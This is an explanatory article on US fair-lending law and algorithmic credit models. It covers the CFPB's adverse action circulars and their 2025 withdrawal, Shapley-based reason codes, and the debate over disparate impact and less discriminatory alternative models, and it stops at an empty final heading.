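# Criticism and defense of the CFPB's approach to algorithmic credit

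## What did the CFPB ask of lenders that use algorithms?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes and enforces the main federal rules on consumer credit, told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that they must give rejected applicants specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. For years it also treated unintended disparities in lending as possible discrimination. It based both demands on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which bans discrimination in credit and requires lenders to give reasons for denials. Critics, many of them lenders or their lawyers, argue that these demands discouraged better credit models and that the agency made policy without consulting the public. Defenders argue that the demands protected borrowers from errors and biases that applicants have little other way to discover.

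### How a model turns an application into a decision

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan. Its builders search the records of past borrowers for the combination of facts that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. The model then uses the same facts about a new applicant, such as payment history, card balances and income, to produce a score. The lender sets a cutoff, approving applicants above it and refusing those below it, and may send cases near the cutoff to a human reviewer.

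The traditional model is a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor and adds them up. An applicant with a short credit history gets few points for that factor regardless of the rest of the file, so a loan officer can work out by hand where the applicant lost points.

Machine-learning models have no such table of points. One common type adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which sorts applicants through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the card balance is above 60% of the limit and, if so, whether the oldest account is less than two years old. A high balance may greatly lower the score of a newcomer to credit but barely affect that of someone with a twenty-year record, because the effect of one factor depends on the others, sometimes on dozens of them. A lender may therefore be unable to give an applicant a short, accurate explanation of a decision,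 even though it can inspect every step of the calculation.

### The duty to give reasons

Congress added the notice requirement to ECOA in 1976. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the CFPB's rule implementing the act, sets out the details. A lender must send an adverse action notice when it denies an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The notice must either state the principal reasons for the decision or tell the applicant how to get them. For a new application, the lender has 30 days after the file is complete to send it. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

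The CFPB's official comments on the rule carry more weight than ordinary agency advice. The CFPB (2014) stated in an appendix to Regulation B that section 706(e) of ECOA protects a lender that follows these official interpretations in good faith.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains the comments that matter most for algorithms. The stated reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness (the CFPB's example is "age of automobile"). But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help anyone. If a lender combines a score with human review, the reasons must come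 from the stage that the applicant failed.

The comments also let the lender choose its method for picking reasons. They describe two acceptable methods, both suited to scorecards. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as some invented figures show for an applicant who scores 170 points against a cutoff of 200.

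| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 85 | 15 | 88 | 18 |
| Card balances | 40 | 50 | 10 | 68 | 28 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| Age of accounts | 45 | 47 | 2 | 50 | 5 |

The first method gives payment history as the leading reason, and the second gives card balances. The CFPB accepts either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results. So even with the simplest kind of model, the reason the lender gives for a denial depends partly on whom it compares the applicant with. Neither method works as written on a model that doesn't assign points to each factor, so lenders have turned to techniques such as SHAP, which explain a decision after the model has made it.

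The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), usually cited as Circular 2022-03, gives two main purposes for adverse action notices, drawn from a 1976 Senate report and later court decisions. The first is deterrence, since a lender that knows it must explain its decisions has less room to discriminate. The second is education, so that applicants can try to improve their credit standing or correct any wrong information the lender used. Both purposes depend on accuracy. If a model marked someone down for their occupation but the notice cites their income, they may spend a year trying to earn more, to no effect, and anyone checking the lender for bias will examine the wrong factor.

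### The two circulars

CFPB circulars answer legal questions for the many bodies that enforce federal consumer credit law, including state attorneys general and bank regulators. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB concluded that lenders must still give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Nor can it cite a "lack of understanding of its own methods" as a defense.

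Read strictly, the CFPB's guidance limits which models a lender may use as well as how it words its letters, but the CFPB did not ban machine learning or any specific type of model. It addressed explanation techniques only in a footnote, where it said that they approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models." It did not say what would count as validation, and much of the technical dispute is about that question.

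The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with wording. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender with an unusual model might tick whichever box comes closest. The agency told lenders they may rely on the checklist only if the ticked reasons are specific and accurate. Otherwise they must amend the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

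In one of the CFPB's examples, an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply, the CFPB wrote, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it predicts income. In another, a lender cuts a cardholder's limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of establishment, its location or the kind of goods. The CFPB cited a similar case from 2008, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines because of behavior that included shopping at pawn shops and night clubs.

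### Two kinds of discrimination

A lender's decision can be unlawful even if its notice is accurate. The CFPB noted in the same circular that using a factor such as shopping behavior might itself violate ECOA if it amounts to discrimination. The act prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Lawyers distinguish two ways a lender might violate it.

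Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. A clear example is requiring a higher score from women than from men. Disparate treatment also includes deliberately using a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as postal codes chosen because they track race.

Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks adequate justification. It requires no intent. Regulation B called the test for it the "effects test", and the analysis conventionally runs in three steps:

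1. The challenger shows that a particular practice falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model or policy that serves the need about as well with a smaller disparity.

The official comments long used the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line. That minimum could exclude women and minority applicants at higher rates, but the lender could probably keep it if income demonstrably relates to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Algorithms raise a broader concern, because a model that never receives an applicant's race can still approve one racial group less often when many of its inputs correlate with race. Adverse action notices alone will not reveal this, because each notice concerns one person and a disparity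 shows up only across thousands of decisions.

### Did the circulars make new law?

Industry objected to the CFPB's procedure as well as to what it asked of lenders. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and take comments before it binds the public with a new rule. The CFPB did neither for the circulars. *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis by the financial policy firm FedFin, described the 2022 circular as another of the agency's "novel rulings that preclude public notice and comment". AFSA (2025), the trade association for consumer lenders, later asked the CFPB's incoming director to stop "rulemaking via guidance".

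Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at Covington & Burling, made the most detailed case against the second circular in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. They argued that it contradicted the official comments. In effect, they questioned why a lender that need not describe how or why a factor counted must break "purchasing history" down into shops and goods. They also saw a conflict with the first circular, in which the CFPB had said that the legal requirement is the same for every kind of model, because the CFPB was now calling specificity "particularly important" for complex algorithms. They read the second circular as another sign of hostility to new technology from an agency that had once encouraged AI lending through no-action letters.

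The CFPB's reply is in the circulars themselves. It classed them as general statements of policy, which the act exempts from public comment, and wrote that they impose no legal requirements on outside parties. It cited the statute, Regulation B or the official comments for nearly every proposition. Its critics agree with it on the central point. Mogilnicki and Stein concede that Regulation B has for decades directed lenders not to tick the closest box when the listed reasons are not the ones they used. The American Bankers Association, which complained that the CFPB had not consulted banks, accepted that an inaccurate reason copied from a sample form does not comply.

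The reply seems right for most of what the circulars contain. A lender that scored an applicant's profession but reports income as the reason has named the wrong factor, and the old comments already forbade that. The reply is weaker on purchasing history. Naming the type of shop arguably just describes the factor more exactly, and Regulation B has long made a similar distinction, under which a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". But the old comments never settled how finely a lender must divide a factor built from hundreds of transactions. The CFPB was extending the law to a new case, and public comment might have produced a clearer standard.

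### The withdrawal, and what stayed binding

Mogilnicki and Stein also warned that guidance issued without consultation is easy for the next administration to rescind. Nineteen months later, on May 12, 2025, the CFPB under Acting Director Russell Vought withdrew 67 guidance documents, again without public comment. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes both circulars and a 2012 bulletin on lending discrimination.

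The CFPB gave three reasons for withdrawing the guidance in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It would issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the cost of compliance. It was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, so it had less need for interpretations to guide that work. It also saw no reliance interests strong enough to justify keeping the documents, since everyone understands that guidance is generally not binding. The agency added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it might reissue some of the guidance after review.

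Consumer advocates pointed out that little law had changed. The National Consumer Law Center, in an article for practicing lawyers (NCLC (2025)), wrote that the statutes, regulations and official comments were unchanged, and that the regulations and comments had gone through public comment. It also wrote that the CFPB had criticized no specific interpretation. That is slightly overstated, because the CFPB did fault a 2023 opinion on fees for account information and claimed that "many" of its past interpretations were inconsistent with statute. But the CFPB identified no error in either circular on adverse action notices. Courts can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, and state officials, other federal agencies and private plaintiffs can still enforce ECOA.

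Today lenders must still give specific and accurate principal reasons for an adverse action, whatever model they use, but no CFPB circulars on how that duty applies to algorithms remain in force. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule of April 22, 2026, and declared that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability.

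## Can SHAP and similar methods give the reasons the law requires?

SHAP and similar methods can usually find factors that counted against a rejected applicant. They can't determine which of those factors are the principal reasons, because that depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with and how it treats factors that interact. Even a reason that accurately reflects what the model did in that case can be too vague for Regulation B, or specific enough for the law but unhelpful to the applicant.

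### The Shapley value

Most of these methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the players are the factors in an application. The amount to divide is the gap between the model's prediction for the rejected applicant and its prediction for some comparison. The share of a factor k is

φₖ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

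Here n is the number of factors, S is any set of factors that leaves out k, and s is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's prediction when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison's. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when k switches to the applicant's value after the factors in S have switched. The left-hand bracket weights this change by the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The sum runs over every S, so φₖ is the average effect of switching k over all orders. The φₖ values for all the factors always add up to the whole gap between the applicant's prediction and the comparison's.

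On a scorecard, the order in which factors are added makes no difference. A factor's Shapley value is the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the comparison on that factor, which is also what the methods in the official comments measure. Averaging over orders matters only for models in which factors interact.

Ordinary SHAP fills in the missing factors with values from a population. Its v(S) is the model's average prediction given the applicant's values for the factors in S, so the result explains why this applicant's prediction differs from the average. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed using a variant called Baseline Shapley, which takes the missing values from one reference profile that the lender would approve. It therefore divides up the gap between a refusal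 and an approval, which is closer to what a notice has to explain. The calculation is also simpler, since with ten factors the lender can get an exact answer by running the model on 1,024 combinations.

### From a denial to a notice

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten factors modeled on credit bureau data. In their example, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 25%. They measured risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. Higher values mean greater risk, and the 25% cutoff equals log-odds of −1.10.

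1. Choose a reference profile. They used the 75th percentile of each factor, which gave a 1.6% chance of default, or −4.12 in log-odds.
2. Compute the contributions. One rejected applicant had an 85.8% chance of default, or 1.80, so there was a gap of 5.91 to divide.
3. Group related inputs into reasons that an applicant would recognize. Three inputs measured late payment, for example, and two measured recent credit inquiries.
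4. Rank the groups and name the top few.

Before grouping, the two largest contributions for this applicant came from the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.850) and the total amount past due (1.712), so a notice listing two reasons would have given the same reason twice. After grouping, the top two reasons were late payment and the age of the applicant's credit history.

| Group | Sum of separate contributions | Contribution computed as a group |
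|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Age of credit history | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilization | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ because a group's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its members' values. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, warn that a lender therefore can't, in general, get reasons by adding up standard SHAP output field by field. (Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) The lender has to define the groups first and then switch each group as a whole.

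The main argument for grouping inputs is that many are correlated. Utilization is the card balance divided by the limit, so changing only the balance produces a record that no real applicant could have. The model was not trained on such records, so its predictions for them are unreliable. But grouping makes the reason vaguer. A large contribution from "revolving credit" could come from a high balance or a low limit, and the lender must still find a description specific enough for the notice.

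### Factors that count only together

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which the Wells Fargo procedure works as designed but omits what the applicant most needs to know. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds of default when both are present, and nothing when only one is. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the file.

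History gets credit for the full 4 in the half of all orders where utilization switches first, and nothing in the other half, so its average credit is 2. Utilization also averages 2.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either listed one. If the credit bureau had misreported the card balance, one of the omitted factors, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

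Ranking factors by the right-hand column, the obvious remedy, can omit the reasons for a penalty, as Shanklin and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose the model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and an applicant does badly on both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets an individual effect of zero and the notice mentions neither, however large the penalty. The Shapley value would split the penalty evenly between them.

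The right-hand column also counts the joint penalty twice, so it adds up to 13.5 when the whole gap is only 9.5. If "principal" means bearing the largest share of the gap, the Shapley ranking is right. If it means mattering most to this applicant's result, the individual effects are a better guide in the first case but fail in the second. The official comments prohibit a lender from leaving out a principal reason but contain no rule for treating a joint effect. A careful lender could compute both rankings and have someone review the files where they differ.

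### Compared with whom?

The official comments describe two groups with which a denied applicant can be compared. Comparison with applicants near the cutoff shows what separated the applicant from a bare approval, while comparison with the average of all applicants shows what was unusual about the file. The average applicant may be well above the cutoff or below it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cutoff, since a notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved. The choice of reference mattered a lot for another applicant in the Wells Fargo demonstration, whose 29.4% chance of default was only 0.22 above the cutoff in log-odds but 3.24 above the 75th-percentile reference. More than 90% of the gap the method divided up was therefore the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point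 on the cutoff instead, but point out that the cutoff line is itself an estimate and that a reference which moves with each applicant is harder to explain to customers.

*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) reported this sensitivity for three explanation methods applied to a neural network. Sudjianto and Burakov have since measured how often it changes the leading reason, even when every reference comes from just inside the cutoff.

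They simulated credit bureau records in five runs of 300,000, so that they knew every applicant's true risk. They then trained a boosted decision tree model and rejected the riskiest 20%. In each run they explained 400 rejections with Baseline Shapley, comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose these 50 either at random or by taking the people whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of rejected applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for about 7%.

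Sudjianto and Burakov compared one applicant with two groups of applicants who had narrowly passed. The applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The first group, drawn at random, also used 53% of their limits on average, and only about half had any late accounts. In that comparison, delinquency contributed 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. The second group, chosen for their similarity to the applicant, had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits. This time revolving credit contributed 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large. A lender could defend either comparison because both use applicants who narrowly passed, but the choice would determine whether the applicant's leading reason was delinquency or revolving credit.

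Most of their paper concerns a separate quantity, conditional weight of evidence, which measures how much learning a characteristic changes the estimated odds of default once the rest of the file is known. If similar applicants default 10% of the time, and learning a person's card usage raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. The better of their two main estimators had a typical error of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the characteristic, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for the other. For the applicant discussed above, the true values were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. Both indicated higher risk, and the choice of reference affected only which ranked first. But Sudjianto and Burakov are clear that this measure is not an adverse action reason, because it describes the applicant's risk and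 a notice has to describe the lender's decision.

### Tests of commercial tools

The nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford ran the most extensive test of tools that lenders can buy, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). Five companies each named four factors behind 3,000 credit card rejections, which the researchers had generated by applying a model to real credit bureau data. The researchers also tested four open-source tools.

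Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. For each rejected applicant, they looked for another who matched on the four named factors. If the model accepted the second applicant, something other than those factors must have caused the first one's rejection.

| How the tool picked four factors | Matches accepted, complex models | Matches accepted, simple logistic model |
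|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest adverse contributions | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 27% |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the applicant, was barely better than chance on complex models. SHAP did well when it ranked factors by how much they raised the predicted risk. It did worse when it ranked them only by the size of their contribution, presumably because some large contributions helped the applicant. A lender could easily rank factors this way by mistake, but the error is simple to correct.

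The tools often gave different factors from each other. On complex models, two SHAP tools of the better kind had an average of only 1.8 of their four factors in common for the same applicant and model. Blattner and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to fine distinctions, such as between 30-day and 60-day delinquencies, and say that broader categories resolve it. This seems too favorable to the tools, since sorting factors into 14 kinds of information raised the overlap only to 2.25 out of four. The overlap exceeded three only when they used four loan-product categories, which would be too broad for a notice.

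The data provider had masked the names of some factors in the test, so nobody could check whether the tools' output would lead to accurate written reasons in the notice.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposing view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges lenders and others making such decisions to use interpretable models instead. In credit, the strongest candidate is an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each factor, as a scorecard does, except that the effect can follow a curve.

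Such a model avoids most of the difficulties above. It has no joint effects to divide, so the order of switching doesn't change the contributions, and a group's contribution is the sum of its parts. The contributions still depend on the choice of reference, as they do for a scorecard.

However, an additive model can't learn that a high balance matters more for someone new to credit. Some designs allow a few pairs of factors to interact, and the lender can inspect each pair. These interactions bring back the problem of dividing joint effects between factors, though on a smaller scale.

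These studies leave unclear how much accuracy a lender would give up. Blattner and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Their logistic model scored 0.820 and their boosted trees 0.871, but the logistic model used far fewer inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. Nair and colleagues constrained their neural network so that more late payments or inquiries could only raise the predicted risk. On new data the constrained network scored 0.797 on the same measure and the unconstrained one 0.787. That is encouraging, since without such constraints a notice can cite an improvement, such as fewer late payments, as a reason for denial. But the data were simulated, and the constrained network was still not additive.

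In its 2022 circular, the CFPB worried that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model. Defenders of these methods have a good reply to this common objection. LIME does approximate the model, and so do the shortcuts that make SHAP practical with hundreds of inputs. But Baseline Shapley, applied to a handful of groups of inputs, uses the model's own predictions and exactly divides the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score. The remaining disputes are about which gap to divide and how. Even so, a lender would do well to fit an additive model to the same inputs first. If that model is nearly as accurate, it's hard to justify taking on those disputes.

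### Legal sufficiency and usefulness

An accurate explanation of a model's output does not automatically meet the legal requirements for a notice. The official comments do not mention Shapley values, so a lender using them would have to argue that the results are close enough to those of the accepted comparisons. That argument is reasonable, especially if the values are calculated against a reference near the cutoff, but the lender has no assurance that it would succeed. The lender must also report any reasons that came from outside the model, such as a rule against lending to anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

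Language models are making denial letters easier to write. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned SHAP output into a fluent letter telling the applicant that the 48-month loan they wanted was far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The letter matched the SHAP results in every value, direction and rank, but it could be no more faithful to the credit model than those results were.

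A reason can also be faithful and specific but still confuse the person who receives it. The applicant with the late account had a credit history of more than 24 years. In the comparison with the randomly drawn references, the age of that history was still the second-largest factor against the applicant, because Sudjianto and Burakov designed their simulation so that older files fared worse at high utilization. The official comments would still require the lender to state a principal reason like that.

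Counterfactual methods search for a small set of changes that would have turned the refusal into an approval. Because they test changes in combination, they can handle both of the cases above. If two factors lead to refusal only together, the search can show that correcting one is enough. If either factor alone is enough for refusal, it can show that both must change.

Keeping the list short and realistic is difficult. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) tested a method for boosted trees whose recommendations can include up to thirteen factors. Making only the three most important changes still reversed the decision in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the test, and making eight did so in at least 97%. Blattner and colleagues set companies the harder task of finding changes that an applicant could plausibly make within a year. For complex models, a few changes were often not enough to reverse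 the decision unless they were impractically large.

A model also cannot predict every effect of a change. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card with a personal loan improves one factor and worsens another. Applicants cannot change some principal reasons, such as a past default, so a list of feasible steps would leave them out.

For these reasons, a counterfactual should accompany the statement of reasons but can't replace it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 Senate report's expectation that applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Congress did not also require lenders to give applicants a plan for getting approved.

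## Should lenders answer for unintended disparities in their models?

There is a good case for holding a lender responsible when another model would have predicted default about as well and refused fewer people in a disadvantaged group. The case weakens as the alternative becomes less accurate, and no court or agency has set how much accuracy a lender must be willing to lose. Whether ECOA makes lenders responsible for unintended disparities is a separate question. The CFPB now thinks it does not, but the Supreme Court has never decided this.

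### The three steps with numbers

Suppose a lender's model scores 8,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B. The figures in this example are invented. Accuracy again means how reliably the model ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters.

| | Lender's model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,640 (58%) |
| Group B approved | 840 (42%) | 1,000 (50%) |
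| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.840 | 0.836 |

The challenger begins with the approval ratio of 0.70. The law sets no formal threshold. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithmic UDAP* that regulators have looked for a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter, and that some commentators would count any approval ratio below 0.90 as large enough. The ratio here is well below that.

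The lender must then justify the model, which is usually not hard. It shows that the scores predict default and that it needs such predictions to lend profitably. If group B has defaulted more often in the past, the lender will also argue that the gap reflects a real difference in risk.

Finally, the challenger presents the alternative model. It makes the same number of loans and is slightly less accurate (0.836 compared with 0.840), but it approves 160 more people from group B and 160 fewer from group A. The alternative does not have to eliminate the gap between the groups. The lender loses if a court accepts that the less accurate model serves the lender's needs equally well.

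Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, note that courts rarely reach this step and that regulators' cases typically settle before anyone develops the standard. Lenders and bank examiners have mostly worked out the standard together in private.

### Why a fairer model often exists

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a less discriminatory model almost always exists. Many different models can predict default equally well while approving different people. The model a developer ends up with depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as which past borrowers are in the training sample. A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairer models.

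They conclude that the law should require lenders to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory alternative before using a model that produces a disparity. Developers already compare many candidate models, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the money to do so. They acknowledge that no court has yet considered such a duty.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that when two groups repay at different rates, accuracy and equal approval must conflict only if the model is extremely accurate. This answers a possible objection from lenders that the two must always conflict in such cases. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as the share of good borrowers it approves minus a weighted share of bad borrowers it approves. The weight is set to 1 here.

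Suppose that 90% of the 8,000 applicants in group A and 80% of the 2,000 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, scores 1 and leaves a gap of 10 points. The way to close the gap with the smallest drop in score is to refuse 800 of the 8,800 good borrowers, all from group A, which lowers the score to about 0.91. So for any model that scores below that, another way of choosing applicants scores at least as well with no gap. Real credit models may score far below that limit. A vendor interviewed for another study used 0.5 as its example of a baseline Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the highest score a model reaches at any cutoff.

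The proof assumes that someone knows who will repay, so it refutes the objection without showing that a usable fairer model exists. Experiments are better evidence that one does. Laufer and colleagues retrained an income-prediction model up to 100 times on random resamples of 1994 census data and kept the version with the smallest gap on separate data. On average, the gap on fresh data shrank as the number of attempts rose, and the model stayed as useful.

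Skeptics also complain that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. A lender can stop once the expected cut in the disparity from training another model is no more than c/b, where c is the cost of training the model and b is the value the lender places on each point cut. At $1,000 per model and $100,000 per point, that is a hundredth of a point. The lender doesn't know the expected cut, so the researchers derived an upper limit for it from the models already trained. On public credit and housing data, the gains were down to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than ten. The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a lender might still find a fairer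 model by changing the inputs.

### How lenders search

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* about what lenders do in practice. Outside mortgages, lenders generally lack data on applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. If they find a disparity, most remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrows. An engineer called this "an old school method" that no longer works. In a model with hundreds of correlated inputs, the remaining ones probably carry much the same information as the one removed.

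A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. At the other extreme, one lawyer's firm often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them. The interviews included no one from a small lender, and staff may have described their employers' practices too favorably.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun offer a more rigorous method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Their program searches every such model that refuses no more good borrowers and approves no more bad ones than the lender's model does. It either finds the one with the smallest disparity or proves that no linear model improves on the lender's. That proof would be useful to a lender, although it holds only for linear models and for the data used.

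Laufer and colleagues explain that good results on past data are not enough, because a plaintiff who has the records can nearly always construct a rule that looks both more accurate and fairer on them but would fail on new applicants. They therefore want courts to ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to do better in future, and to be wary of one far more complex than the lender's model. They also warn against judging lenders in hindsight. If two models looked identical before launch, the lender could not have known that later data would favor the one it passed over.

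### How close is close enough?

Courts and agencies have variously required an alternative to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or just able to serve the same purpose. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which applies a similar test to housing, changed its position on cost. Hays and colleagues quote its 2020 statement that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" and its 2023 statement that an alternative would not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost".

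Lenders use several rules of thumb, according to *Algorithmic UDAP*. Some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the original. The invented alternative is 0.4 points below, so it would qualify. Others accept anything within the original's margin of error. If the lender tested its model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,200 defaulted, that margin would run from roughly 0.826 to 0.854, so the alternative would also qualify. This rule is somewhat generous, because testing both models on the same borrowers measures the difference between them more precisely than it measures either score. But some lenders accept no loss. A vendor told Black and colleagues that modelers would call a change of 0.000001 in accuracy meaningful.

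Another vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, yet refuse a smaller loss that would narrow a racial gap. The criticism seems fair, because a lender that tolerates a loss for its own convenience can hardly call the same loss a business necessity. But a loss of two points could cost a large lender a great deal of money, so it doesn't follow that every lender should accept one. A forecast in dollars would be a better basis for the argument, and some lenders already make one.

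### Does the search itself discriminate?

Critics of disparate-impact liability say it pushes lenders to make decisions based on race. In the invented example, the lender would choose a model because it approves more people from group B, and 160 people from group A would lose their loans. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case, that the doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales". In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

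The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule of April 22, relies on both. The CFPB also cites an article against the doctrine by Alison Somin, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for limited government. An industry commenter told the agency that the old rule led to "outcome balancing," which raised concerns about reverse discrimination.

Defenders reply that choosing between two neutral models is not disparate treatment. Neither model receives an applicant's race, and each gives identical applications the same score. A lender that added points for applicants of one race, or gave them a lower cutoff, would be breaking the law. It is less clear whether lenders may use race data during training to make a model's scores less dependent on race. One engineer's firm had used such a method, but a bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people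 in the industry don't think they can.

The majority opinion in *Ricci* helps both sides. The Court held that New Haven had discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better, without strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A lender comparing models before launch is in much the same position, so the defenders' reply looks right for an ordinary search among models. It is weaker if a lender replaces a working model solely because of its racial results.

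Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal added that credit is not zero-sum, but it can be when a lender has a fixed amount to lend and must refuse someone. A better answer is that the 160 people in group A had no special claim to the original model. If that model is hardly more accurate than the alternative, another run of the same training process might have refused many of them anyway.

The interviews give little sign of racial balancing, though staff would be unlikely to volunteer it. Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build models. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis that had found the problem. Another lender limits how often its modelers can run an automatic bias test, in case they work out applicants' race from repeated results. Fear of disparate treatment seems to have made these lenders search less effectively.

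### What does ECOA's text allow?

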